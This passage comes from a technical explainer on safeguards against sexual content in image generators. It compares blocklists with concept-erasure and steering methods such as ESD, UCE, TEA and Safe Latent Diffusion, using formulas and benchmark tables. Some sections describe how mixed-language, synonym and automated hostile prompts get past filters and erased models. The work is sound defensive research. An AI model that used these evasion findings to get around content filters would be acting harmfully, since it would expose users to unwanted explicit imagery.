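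Other prompts changed in the opposite direction, including one about a man holding a rope that counted as unsafe until the translation replaced the local word for "rope". Overall, ShieldGemma flagged 4.9% of the mixed-language prompts and 5.5% of the English ones, while Perspective flagged 20.6% and 20.9%, respectively. Mixing languages therefore made the filters much less consistent but only slightly more permissive.

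None of these figures comes from a pure word list, but an English list would miss every Chinese prompt because it has no Chinese words to match. Older generators couldn't handle Chinese either, which limited the harm. When Leng and colleagues translated their 30 long prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion 3.5 models produced damaged or unrelated pictures and no unsafe ones. VILA-U, a newer generator, produced unsafe images 24% of the time. As generators support more languages, a service that relies on a word list needs one for each language.

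### Innocent prompts that the model sexualises

Some users get sexualised pictures they never asked for. OpenAI found in 2023 that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew suggestive images from harmless prompts, including one about a person enjoying a picnic in a park. This happened with people of different genders, but most noticeably with women. *DataPerf* reports that several diffusion models returned unsafe images for an office scene with a secretary. The prompt relied on a stereotype but did not ask for anything sexual.

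The likely cause is the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* warns that a model trained on unfiltered images might return explicit ones in response to seemingly innocuous prompts. A generator learns which pictures tend to accompany which words, so if an ordinary word often appears in the captions of pornographic images, the generator may draw nudity when that word appears in a prompt.

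Schramowski and colleagues traced one such association from the training data to the model. They searched Stable Diffusion's training collection for the images closest to a neutral phrase about the Japanese body, and 90% of the top 100 showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. They then used the model to generate 100 images for each country. More than 75% of those for Japan showed exposed genitalia, compared with an average of 35%. A blocklist could stop these images by banning the word "Japanese", but it would also block harmless requests, such as any for a Japanese garden.

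Filtering the training data did not remove Stable Diffusion 2.1's associations between some non-sexual words and sexual images. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reports that the probability of a sexualised result from that version was 0.77 for prompts about Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. According to *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), versions 1.5 and 2.1 also generated nude women in response to art terms, even when the prompt specified clothes.

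The same prompts can produce very different results in another model. Stable Diffusion XL, a later version, produced safe pictures that plausibly matched all 29 prompts with such indirect terms. It also produced safe pictures for 19 of the 21 prompts with explicit words, though these only partly matched the requests. With this model, a list of art terms would have blocked only harmless pictures, and even the list of explicit words would have prevented few unsafe ones.

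Neutral prompts about women don't always produce sexualised pictures. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people rated generated images of women, men and non-binary people. Negative descriptions of appearance led to more sexualised images whatever the person's gender, while images of women from neutral prompts were rated significantly less sexualised. The older figures therefore apply to particular models and prompts, not to every generator.

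A moderator that reads prompts in context can't prevent unsolicited nudity either, because the context is innocent too. Midjourney announced such a moderator in May 2023. Thalen reports in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art* that early the next year, Boucher asked Midjourney's version 6 for photographs of a beach party and got pictures of naked women. Thalen's outlet, the Daily Dot, got similar results from several prompts, at least one of them mildly suggestive. Midjourney acknowledged in its guidelines that prompts would occasionally produce such images unintentionally, and asked users to delete them.

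OpenAI addressed this problem in DALL·E 3 by checking the generated image. When an image classifier detects suggestive content, the system reruns the same prompt and uses the classifier to steer the new image away from such content. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke unintended suggestive images, the rate of such images had fallen to 0.7% by launch.

### How well does the wording predict the picture?

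Schramowski and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how toxic an I2P prompt was and how likely it was to produce an inappropriate image. Very few of the prompts are toxic, yet the share of inappropriate images ranged from 34% to 52% across categories and was 35% for sexual content. They concluded that suppressing "bad" words is not a reliable safeguard.

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with four sets of prompts. Perspective scored each prompt's toxicity from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.5 or more counted as high. Three people then labelled each image that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced.

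| Prompt set | Highly toxic prompts | Images with nudity | Images unsafe for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan (forum posts) | 100% | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| I2P | 1.5% | 15.5% | 41.0% |
| Lexica | 1.2% | 13.8% | 54.4% |
| Template | 10.5% | 27.3% | 75.8% |

The 4chan prompts were all highly toxic and almost none of the I2P prompts were, yet the two sets produced nudity about equally often. Chen and colleagues think that many of the forum posts express opinions or lack visual detail, so they give the model little to draw. Leng and colleagues offer another explanation. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures, with flaws such as garbled text or black patches, for 80% of 50 sampled 4chan prompts. When Leng and colleagues replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, 75.5% of the pictures were still damaged. The model apparently failed because of how the posts were written, whether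 or not they were offensive.

This comparison is limited evidence against word lists. A toxicity score estimates how offensive a text is, while a list for sexual content matches particular words, which may be polite. The innocent wording of many I2P prompts is also unsurprising, given how their creators collected them. The table shows that offensive language is a poor guide to what Stable Diffusion 1.4 will draw, but it doesn't show how often an everyday prompt with innocent wording leads to an explicit image.

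OpenAI encountered the same mismatch while training the image classifier for DALL·E 3. To save labour, it first labelled images as unsafe if a text classifier had flagged their prompts, and as safe otherwise. But flagged prompts could still produce safe images, and the wrong labels made the image classifier worse. OpenAI then corrected the labels with a tool that examines the images themselves. On one test, the share of harmless images that the classifier wrongly flagged fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while the share of suggestive images that it caught barely changed (87.6% before, 87.4% after). A service that blocks every flagged prompt still relies on the assumption OpenAI had to abandon, that a flagged prompt will produce an unsafe image.

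### Can moderators fix this with a longer list?

The best defence of blocklists is that moderators can quickly extend them. CoPro's list missed most of the synonyms in the second set, but a moderator could have added them. Many users who want explicit images will also type the obvious word, and a list can stop them without covering every alternative.

Each new blocklist entry tends to be worse than the last, because moderators naturally begin with the words that have the fewest innocent uses. Suppose again that a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, 10,000 of them requests for explicit images. A new entry appears in 5% of the explicit requests that the list doesn't yet catch and 0.5% of the harmless prompts. Even if the list caught nothing before, the entry would block 500 explicit requests and 4,950 harmless ones. About 91% of the new blocks would be mistakes, even though the word is ten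 times as common in explicit requests.

The CoPro results are consistent with this pattern. The list of 578 concepts caught at most 49% of the synonym prompts and blocked at most 39% of the safe ones. The list of 145 concepts caught at most 17% and blocked at most 21%. The comparison is rough because the two lists were tested on different prompts.

Moderators could list whole phrases instead, which would block fewer harmless prompts, but the number of phrases grows quickly. If a scene has four elements and each can be described in ten ways, those 40 expressions combine into 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 descriptions, even without changes in word order. Blocking "horse lying in ketchup" would still allow "cow lying in ketchup" and "horse lying in jam". Blocking the words "ketchup" and "jam" would catch every description that uses them, but it would also block harmless prompts, such as requests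 for pictures of breakfast.

Adding other languages to a blocklist makes it block more harmless prompts. The German word for poison is "Gift", so a list that blocked it in every language would also block English requests for birthday gifts. A program could identify the prompt's language first and apply the list for that language, but no single list would fit a prompt that mixes languages.

Even a very long blocklist can't deal with images that the model sexualises without being asked. If a prompt about a picnic produces a suggestive image, a moderator can only ban words such as "picnic" and "park" or allow the prompt. The prompt usually produces a harmless image, so almost every block would be a mistake. Preventing these suggestive images requires changing the generator or checking its output.

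## How does learned erasure remove a concept from a model?

Erasure methods change a model's weights so that a prompt for an unwanted concept, such as nudity, leads to a different picture. A developer can't find and delete the weights that store nudity, because a diffusion model's knowledge of bodies is spread across many layers, and the same weights help it draw faces, clothes and skin. The methods differ mainly in which weights they change and in how the developer defines the concept.

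### Training against a single word

The developer gives ESD one word, "nudity", and the original model provides the rest of the training material, so the method needs no pictures of naked people. ESD relies on the difference between the two noise estimates used in guidance, which represents what the prompt adds to the picture. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified this difference tenfold and decoded it as an image, they saw patterns typical of the named style or object. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of the difference, whereas ESD trains the model to subtract it.

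The program works with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other learns to match this target:

target = F(x, t) − η × [F(x, c, t) − F(x, t)]

- x is a partly denoised picture, and t is the denoising step it has reached.
- c is the encoded name of the concept.
- F(x, c, t) is the frozen copy's estimate of the noise in x when it receives the name.
- F(x, t) is the frozen copy's estimate when it receives no text (the unconditional estimate).
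- η (eta) is the strength of the erasure, which the developer chooses.

Training then runs as follows.

1. The edited copy starts from random numbers and denoises them with the prompt "nudity", stopping partway. The result is x.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in x twice, with the word and without it.
3. The program combines the two estimates into the target.
4. The edited copy estimates the noise in x with the word "nudity".
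5. The program adjusts the edited copy's weights slightly to bring its estimate closer to the target.
6. The program repeats steps 1 to 5 a thousand times, using one picture each time.

The error in step 5 is the squared distance between the edited copy's estimate and the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the full formula. *CRCE* (2025) classifies ESD as self-distillation, because the model learns from a copy of itself.

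Suppose one of the thousands of numbers in the frozen copy's noise estimate is 0.20 without the word and 0.50 with it, a difference of 0.30. The target is 0.20 minus η times that difference, which is −0.10 for η = 1 and −0.70 for η = 3. The edited copy begins with the same weights as the frozen one, so its first estimate with the word is also 0.50. Training reduces the squared error between the edited copy's estimate and the target, which starts at 0.36 for η = 1 and 1.44 for η = 3.

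Guidance magnifies the change during image generation. With a guidance strength of 7.5, the original model's guided estimate for "nudity" is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45. If the edited model has learned its η = 1 target exactly and its unconditional estimate is still 0.20, its guided estimate is 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.30) = −2.05, so the prompt now pushes the image away from nudity as strongly as it used to push toward it.

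Gandikota and colleagues derived the target from a goal about probabilities. If P(x) is the original model's probability of producing a finished picture x, and P(c|x) is the probability that the picture shows the concept, they want a model whose probabilities are proportional to

P(x) ÷ P(c|x)^η.

If the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, one with a 0.9 probability of showing nudity and the other with a 0.1 probability, setting η = 1 makes the first nine times less likely than the second, and η = 3 makes it 9³ = 729 times less likely. Bayes' rule expresses P(c|x) in terms of the model's probabilities with and without the prompt, and the noise estimates indicate how those probabilities change as the picture changes. Substituting the estimates gives the training target.

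ESD aims to suppress nudity in every picture the model might draw, but every training update uses the word "nudity". It sets no target for a prompt about a picnic or a beach party. Whether the erasure carries over to such prompts depends largely on which weights the training is allowed to change.

Other methods keep this kind of training but choose a different target. *Safe self-Distillation Diffusion* trains the model to treat "nudity" as if the user had typed nothing, which is equivalent to setting η to 0 and would give 0.20 in the example. A developer can also use a broader "anchor" concept as the target, such as by training the model to treat "poodle" as "dog". *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD's target because the model can replace the erased concept with something completely unrelated. It also reports that using anchors can affect neighbouring concepts.

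### Which layers should change?

Gandikota and colleagues proposed two versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. ESD-u changes the rest of the denoising network instead.

ESD-x acts mainly when the prompt mentions the concept. It edits the weights that process the encoded prompt, so it can strongly alter the response to "nudity" while hardly affecting unrelated prompts. This is useful for erasing an artist's style. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, other artists' styles changed very little, whereas with ESD-u, pictures in those styles also lost some of Van Gogh's features.

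ESD-x therefore resembles a word list inside the model, but its matching is less rigid. A blocklist stops only prompts that match an entry. ESD-x relies on a text encoder, which gives similar numbers to phrases with similar meanings, so an edit aimed at one phrase can affect others. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by applying ESD-x to five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then requesting the tower by name. The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. A blocklist containing only those descriptions would have stopped none of the requests. However, the erasure was only partial, and a landmark is a much narrower target than nudity.

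ESD-x works less well on prompts that don't refer to nudity, because its edited weights have little to respond to. Gandikota and colleagues therefore chose ESD-u for nudity. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help to draw things the prompt doesn't name, so training them on "nudity" can also change the response to a prompt about a beach party. But these layers also draw everything else, and ESD's training error doesn't penalize changes to other pictures.

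*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes that removing nudity requires ESD-u. It argues that a developer can do so without training layers outside cross-attention, and suggests that the problem is ESD's subtraction target. It notes that several methods that steer away from a text also struggled to reduce nudity beyond a certain level. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) mainly uses ESD-x in its comparisons because ESD-u can badly damage other concepts. A result reported simply for "ESD" may thus come from either version, which matters for nudity.

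### Editing cross-attention in one calculation

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, UCE, that calculates the new weights directly in less than a minute, whereas ESD reaches them gradually. UCE uses no training pictures and changes only two sets of weights in each cross-attention layer, W_K and W_V. W_K turns the encoded prompt into keys (K), which cross-attention compares with the picture, and W_V turns it into values (V), which the picture receives.

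The developer writes a list of concepts to erase and another of concepts to preserve. UCE then looks for new weights W that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖W·c − v‖² + Σ ‖W·p − W₀·p‖²

The first sum runs over the erased concepts, where c is the encoding of a concept and v is the output the developer wants instead. The second sum runs over the preserved concepts, where p is an encoding and W₀ stands for the original weights. The first sum is small if the erased concepts give their new outputs, and the second is small if the preserved concepts still give their old ones. For nudity, v is the output the original weights give for an empty prompt. For an artist's name, it can be the output for the word "art".

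This is a least-squares problem, the kind that statisticians solve when they fit a line to points, so it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ v·cᵀ + Σ W₀·p·pᵀ) × (Σ c·cᵀ + Σ p·pᵀ)⁻¹

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ denotes the inverse of a matrix (a grid of numbers).

A small example shows what the preserve list does. Suppose each concept is encoded as just two numbers, with nudity at (1, 0), landscape at (0, 1) and swimwear at (0.6, 0.8). The original weights are (2, 1), so the output for nudity is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The developer wants to lower it to 0.5.

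| Concept | Original output | Preserving landscape | Preserving landscape and swimwear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Landscape | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Swimwear | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.55 |

If the developer preserves only landscape, UCE finds the weights (0.5, 1). Nudity and landscape then give exactly the intended outputs, but the output for swimwear falls from 2.00 to 1.10 because its encoding overlaps with that of nudity. If the developer preserves swimwear too, the weights become (0.77, 1.36). Swimwear recovers part of its old output, but nudity is erased less completely and landscape also changes. Real encodings have hundreds of numbers, so UCE can satisfy many more constraints at once. Concepts with similar encodings still conflict, however, and concepts the developer didn't list can change unintentionally.

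UCE extends TIME, an earlier method for changing a model's default assumptions, such as making it draw blue roses when the prompt doesn't give a colour. TIME penalises any large change to the weights but has no list of concepts to protect, so an edit that makes doctors female may also affect teachers. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) describes a version of UCE that combines the preserve list with TIME's penalty. The penalty also ensures that the matrix in the solution has an inverse, which it may lack if the lists contain too few concepts.

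UCE and ESD-x both edit cross-attention, so they are similarly weak at suppressing nudity that the prompt doesn't suggest. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues found that the two methods suppress nudity about equally well. Novello and Tonello report that UCE's direct calculation works less well on Stable Diffusion XL, which has 340 million weights in W_K and W_V, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. They think the larger model spreads information about a concept across many redundant weights, so UCE makes tiny changes everywhere. Their alternative penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights to zero and concentrates the change in the rest, but it requires repeated calculations instead of one.

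Some methods combine training with direct calculation. MACE trains a small add-on for each concept, then merges the add-ons into the model by calculation. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), MACE can remove up to 100 concepts.

### Changing the text encoder

A developer can also change the encoder that converts prompts into numbers, instead of the denoising network that uses them. If the encoder produces the same numbers for a request for nudity as for a request for a clothed person, the network can't distinguish the two requests.

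In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to remove a concept from a model. They used the language model GPT-5.3 Instant to write 50 prompts containing explicit content and five harmless counterparts for each, giving 250 pairs. Each counterpart keeps the rest of the scene. For example, a description of a partly undressed woman in a garden is paired with one of a woman wearing a summer dress in a garden.

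Training alternates between the encoder and a second, temporary network called a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell from the encoded words whether they came from an explicit prompt or a harmless one. The program then adjusts the encoder so that the discriminator mistakes explicit prompts for harmless ones. Left to itself, this process could also spoil the harmless encodings, so the program penalises the encoder whenever they move away from those of the original encoder. The encoder's total error is

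λ₁ × (error from explicit prompts that remain recognisable) + λ₂ × (change in the encodings of harmless prompts).

The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance erasure against preservation. Farashah and colleagues report that training takes five seconds. They discard the discriminator afterwards, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

TEA compares the encodings of individual words, because a single summary of the whole prompt could hide a difference in just one or two words. A text encoder mixes information between words, so an explicit word also alters the encodings of its neighbours and of the marker at the end of the prompt. TEA therefore trains on every word in the prompt. In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) removed the explicit word's own numbers from an encoded prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 still drew sexual content from what remained.

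Farashah and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the edited model can fail. The probability that an explicit prompt produces nudity is no higher than

(the probability that a harmless prompt does) + (the largest gap that any classifier can find between the two kinds of encoding).

If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier labels 60% of explicit encodings and 50% of harmless ones as explicit, then explicit prompts can produce nudity at most 1% + (60% − 50%) = 11% of the time. If the encodings were identical, the classifier would label both groups as explicit equally often, and explicit prompts would produce nudity no more often than harmless ones. This limit applies to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the explicit prompts in the proof, not to every wording a user might invent. The best possible classifier may also find differences that the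 discriminator missed in training.

Measurements of the trained encoder support the explanation. At every layer, a simple classifier was worse at separating explicit prompts from their harmless counterparts than it was with the original encoder. It still easily separated explicit prompts from unrelated photograph captions, so the encoder had not made all text look alike.

Farashah and colleagues chose the text encoder partly because earlier research had traced visual attributes to a few of its components, whereas in the denoising network they are spread widely. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* adds that when AdvUnlearn, another erasure method, was developed, tests of several locations found the text encoder the most robust against hostile prompts. But editing the encoder can remove only what the text expresses. TEA leaves the denoising network unchanged and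 tries to preserve the encodings of harmless prompts, so if the network sexualises a harmless prompt, that prompt should in principle still give much the same picture.

### How does a developer define nudity?

Many erasure methods still begin with a short list of trigger words. ESD uses a single word in its main nudity experiment. Gandikota and colleagues also tested a longer text from Schramowski and colleagues, which lists 20 terms for inappropriate content in general, including "sexual" and "nudity". UCE needs the encoded name of each concept it erases.

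Unlike a blocklist, erasure can affect more than the words the developer chooses, but the developer can't inspect the result as easily. Erasing "nudity" targets whatever the model associates with that word, which may leave out some kinds of sexual image and include some harmless ones. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", for example, the edited model sometimes removed the crosses and kept the buildings.

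*CRCE* criticises ESD for focusing on the named concept and ignoring related ones. A common remedy is to have a language model suggest related concepts. Tu and colleagues ask one for words associated with the concept, then synonyms, then sentences that use them. They encode the sentences and extract the main directions along which the encodings vary. These directions define a region of meaning, which their program removes from every word of a user's prompt before generating the picture, without changing the image generator's weights.

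Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use words and pictures together in *Beyond Text Prompts*. First, GPT-5 expands the concept's name into a set of varied descriptions. At each training step, the program blends the encoded descriptions in random proportions that add up to 100%, such as 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third. This constraint keeps the blends from straying into unrelated meanings. The model trains on many intermediate meanings as well as the original phrases.

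Li and colleagues generate the pictures for this method by prompting the unedited model with the concept's name. The program picks one, adds noise to it and analyses it at several sizes. It then passes the picture and the blended text to the edited model and trains that model toward the same kind of target as ESD: the unconditional estimate minus a multiple of the concept's contribution. Reference pictures can supply visual details that a word leaves vague, but they can also make the erasure too broad. If every picture of a gun shows a hand holding a small dark object, the model may become worse at drawing cameras. Li and colleagues use the analysis at several sizes to separate the concept from things that merely look like it.

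Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that broad concepts need more than one definition. Violence, for example, can mean bloodshed, a gunfight or a riot, and they show cases where earlier methods removed the blood but left the other two. To find such variants, they wrote 400 prompts for each broad concept, plus a matching version of each prompt with the concept left out. They generated four images from every prompt and encoded the images with CLIP.

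The program subtracts the encoding of a picture without the concept from the encoding of a matching picture with it. The difference roughly describes what the concept added. If each prompt has four pictures and the program compares every picture with the concept to every matching picture without it, 400 prompt pairs give 400 × 4 × 4 = 6,400 differences. The program groups similar differences and takes the centre of each group as a prototype. It then searches for text-like numbers whose CLIP encoding matches each prototype as closely as possible. The model can take these numbers as a prompt, though they may not correspond to any real words.

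When a user submits a prompt, the program finds the closest prototype and steers the picture away from it only if the match is close enough. The prototypes can represent kinds of sexual image that no single word describes. But the method still depends on words at the start, because its pictures come from 400 prompts that somebody wrote. A variant that appears in none of them may not get a prototype.

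### Steering leaves the weights unchanged

Negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion (Schramowski and colleagues), SAFREE and the method of Cai and colleagues all suppress a concept during generation without editing the model. Researchers often call these methods concept erasure, but they are not learned erasure in the sense of a lasting change to the weights. The label "training-free" can also mislead, because some researchers apply it to UCE, which does change the weights.

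A negative prompt is the simplest kind of steering. In the guidance formula, U + s × (P − U), the program replaces the unconditional estimate, U, with the estimate for the unwanted text, N:

N + s × (P − N)

As before, P is the estimate for the user's prompt and s is the guidance strength. The formula applies to every part of the picture, even where the user's prompt is unrelated to the unwanted text.

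Safe Latent Diffusion is more selective. Schramowski and colleagues keep the unconditional estimate as the starting point and subtract a correction, g, inside the brackets:

U + s × (P − U − g), where g = m × (N − U).

N now comes from Schramowski and colleagues' list of 20 terms. The program calculates m separately for each number in the picture. It sets m to 0 unless P − N is below a small threshold, which they recommend setting between 0 and 0.03. Below the threshold, m grows with the distance between P and N, up to a maximum of 1.

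The following example uses U = 0.20, P = 0.50, s = 7.5, a threshold of 0.01 and a strength setting of 1,000, so m reaches its maximum in the first row.

| Estimate for unwanted text (N) | Ordinary guidance | Negative prompt | Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 2.45 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2.45 | 3.10 | 2.45 |

In the first row, the user's prompt and the unwanted text change this part of the picture in nearly the same direction, and both methods cancel most of that change. In the second row, the two estimates differ widely, and the negative prompt still alters the result, but Safe Latent Diffusion does not.

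Safe Latent Diffusion has a setting that delays its corrections for several steps, which preserves the overall composition and changes only finer details. Another setting strengthens a correction that keeps pointing in the same direction from one step to the next.

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) works on the encoded prompt instead. It encodes a list of unwanted keywords and treats the directions they define as an unsafe region. To find the words in a prompt that point toward this region, the program leaves out each word in turn and measures how far the average of the remaining words lies from the region. A larger distance suggests that the missing word was pulling the prompt toward unsafe content, so the program flags the word if the distance is more than 1% above the average for the other words.

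SAFREE removes only the part of a flagged word's encoding that points into the unsafe region, because deleting the whole word could spoil the rest of the prompt. If a word had the encoding (3, 4) and the first number measured nudity, it would become (0, 4). A further adjustment keeps the new encoding close to the meanings already in the prompt. SAFREE then uses the altered prompt for some of the denoising steps. A formula sets the number of steps based on how much the alteration changed the prompt. With the published settings, it gives between five and nine, with more steps for larger changes.

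Steering calculates a correction every time someone makes a picture, while ESD trains the model to produce a similar correction by itself. Steering therefore takes more computation per picture. Safe Latent Diffusion makes an extra noise estimate at each step, so a 50-step picture needs 150 estimates instead of 100. An ESD model needs no extra estimates, but its developer must choose a single strength for everyone. With steering, an operator can vary the strength from user to user without keeping several models, and can change the list of terms immediately.

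### Adapting erasure to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Researchers designed most early erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4. *EraseAnything++* (2026) explains two differences in newer models that matter for erasure. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the older denoising network with a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that processes text and image together. They also follow a straight path from noise to picture, and at each step they predict a velocity (the direction and speed along that path) instead of the noise.

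A developer can fairly easily adapt the ESD formula to models that predict velocity instead of noise, because it needs only the difference between a prediction with the concept's name and one without it. EraseAnything, a 2025 method for FLUX, does this. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), EraseAnything also penalises the model for attending to the concept's words, and its training balances erasing the target from one set of prompts with preserving unrelated concepts in another. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) applies the same idea to steering, removing the concept's contribution to the velocity during generation.

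Choosing which weights to train is harder in the newer models because they have no separate cross-attention layers, so the distinction between ESD-x and ESD-u has no exact equivalent. *GEM* (2026) adapts ESD to FLUX by training the query and key weights in the blocks that process text and image together. These weights control which pieces of text and image influence one another, but they also affect how parts of the image relate to each other.

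UCE faces a more basic obstacle in FLUX because it needs a fixed encoding of "nudity" for which it can calculate a new output. Every cross-attention layer in the older models receives the encoded prompt directly, but each block in FLUX passes on text already mixed with the image, so the later blocks receive a different encoding for every picture. *GEM* therefore applies UCE only to the layers through which text first enters the network. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as independent of architecture, but this holds only for models with suitable cross-attention weights to edit.

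Changing the text encoder avoids both problems, since the rest of the model stays the same. Farashah and colleagues trained encoders for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and then used them in FLUX.1-dev without further training. However, both models use more than one encoder. FLUX combines CLIP with T5, a separate language model, so erasing a concept from one may leave it available through the other. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports that replacing only the CLIP encoder in FLUX removed about half of the nudity.

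Many older erasure methods have not been carried over to newer image generators. *GEM* leaves two of them, RECELER and STEREO, out of its comparison because they or their published code did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. Older methods can also fail on generators that build an image piece by piece, as a language model writes text. For instance, MACE relies on a schedule of denoising steps, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* reports that it can't be used on these generators.

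## How much sexual content does erasure suppress, and what else does it damage?

In ESD's first published test, in 2023, Gandikota and colleagues erased "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the number of I2P images that NudeNet flagged fell from 796 to 134. That is an 83% drop, compared with 48% for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. When they checked the images for male genitalia by hand, they found that ESD had removed all of them and filtering had removed 60%.

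ESD did little measurable harm to everyday pictures. On 30,000 COCO captions, FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68 and the CLIP score fell from 0.1592 to 0.1585. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that FID improved because COCO's photographs contain no nudity, so a model that draws less nudity produces images more like them. Stronger erasure (η = 3 instead of 1) worsened FID to 17.27 but barely changed the CLIP score, which was 0.1586.

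### Thirteen methods on the same prompts

Chen and colleagues compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, published their study in 2025 as *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models*. They used the four prompt sets whose toxicity they had measured (I2P, 4chan, Lexica and Template) and generated between one and 20 images per prompt. A model that answers questions about pictures judged whether each image showed nudity, violence or horror. They scored each method by its erasure proportion:

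(N₀ − N) ÷ N₀

N₀ is the number of unsafe images from the original model, and N is the number after erasure. A method that removes every unsafe image scores 100%, and one that adds unsafe images gets a negative score.

Chen and colleagues first gave the text-based methods a list of 14 words covering all three themes. They then tested each theme separately, using four words for nudity. They generated training images from the same words for methods that also need pictures. They used an automated tool to write 150 hostile prompts intended to make protected models produce nudity. The table gives erasure proportions for eight of the 13 methods.

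| Method | All three themes, four prompt sets | Nudity only, I2P | Nudity only, hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 92% | 97% | 94% |
| Steering: negative prompt | 72% | 83% | 6% |
| Steering: Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | 58% | 67% | 3% |
| Changed weights: AdvUnlearn | 71% | 72% | 92% |
| Changed weights: SalUn | 64% | 81% | 74% |
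| Changed weights: MACE | 34% | 65% | 92% |
| Changed weights: UCE | 26% | 65% | 49% |
| Changed weights: ESD-u | 5% | 64% | 44% |

Chen and colleagues concluded from the first column that steering during generation generally works better than changing the weights. They attribute the edited models' poor results to settings that suit one concept but not another, and found this problem especially pronounced in ESD-u. Horror also lowers ESD-u's score. It was the most common theme in the images, and ESD-u removed only 7% of the horror from I2P even when it targeted only "horror" and a related phrase.

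Steering has a much smaller advantage over erasure when the target is nudity alone. Given only the word "nudity" as its target, ESD-u removed 72% of the nude images from I2P, compared with 68% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting. SalUn, which finds the weights most involved in unsafe pictures and retrains them, removed 81% with 200 training images. With 1,000, it removed 97%, matching the strongest steering.

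The ranking of the methods changed again with hostile prompts. Negative prompts and medium steering had removed most of the nudity from I2P, but they removed almost none here. AdvUnlearn did well, probably because its training includes hostile prompts. MACE trains on unsafe pictures and links them to safe concepts, which Chen and colleagues think makes it depend less on a prompt's wording. The strongest steering also worked, so steering is not necessarily weak against hostile prompts.

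Filtering the training data reduced nudity very little in this test. Across the four prompt sets, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced only 4% fewer nude images than version 1.4, and on three of the sets it produced more. Gandikota and colleagues found a much larger reduction with version 2.0, but Stability AI filtered the data for 2.1 less aggressively, and the two studies used different detectors.

### Results on newer image models

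Methods that work on Stable Diffusion 1.4 can fail on later versions. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested versions 1.4 and 3 on the same 200 nudity prompts, selected because version 1.4 produced nudity in all five trial images for each. The paper's method, CeFlune, looks for parts of the model that behave differently when the prompt names the concept than when the prompt is empty, and retrains only those parts. The table includes CLIP scores, multiplied by 100, for Stable Diffusion 3 on 200 ordinary captions.

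| Method | Images with nudity, version 1.4 | Images with nudity, version 3 | CLIP score, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 47.5% | 25.4 |
| UCE | 21% | 50.5% | 25.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 42% | 27% | 24.6 |
| SalUn | 9.5% | 19.5% | 25.3 |
| ESD | 31.5% | 15% | 25.4 |
| EraseAnything++ | not tested | 9% | 23.5 |
| CeFlune | 6% | 9% | 24.9 |
| CASteer | not tested | 1.5% | 25.3 |
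| ConceptPrune | 14.5% | 0% | 15.3 |

UCE removed most of the nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but had no detectable effect on version 3, where the difference of three percentage points could easily be chance with 200 images. Li, Liu and colleagues adapted UCE, ESD, SalUn and ConceptPrune to version 3 themselves, so poor results could reflect the adaptation as well as the method. ConceptPrune, which switches off selected weights, eliminated nudity from version 3 but also badly damaged its ability to follow ordinary captions. On version 1.4, it slightly raised the CLIP score.

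CASteer, a steering method, had the best combination of low nudity and intact ordinary pictures on version 3. It was much less reliable on other concepts, so a good result for one concept is weak evidence about another. With CASteer set to erase garbage trucks, they still appeared in 93% of the images, compared with 90% from the unedited model.

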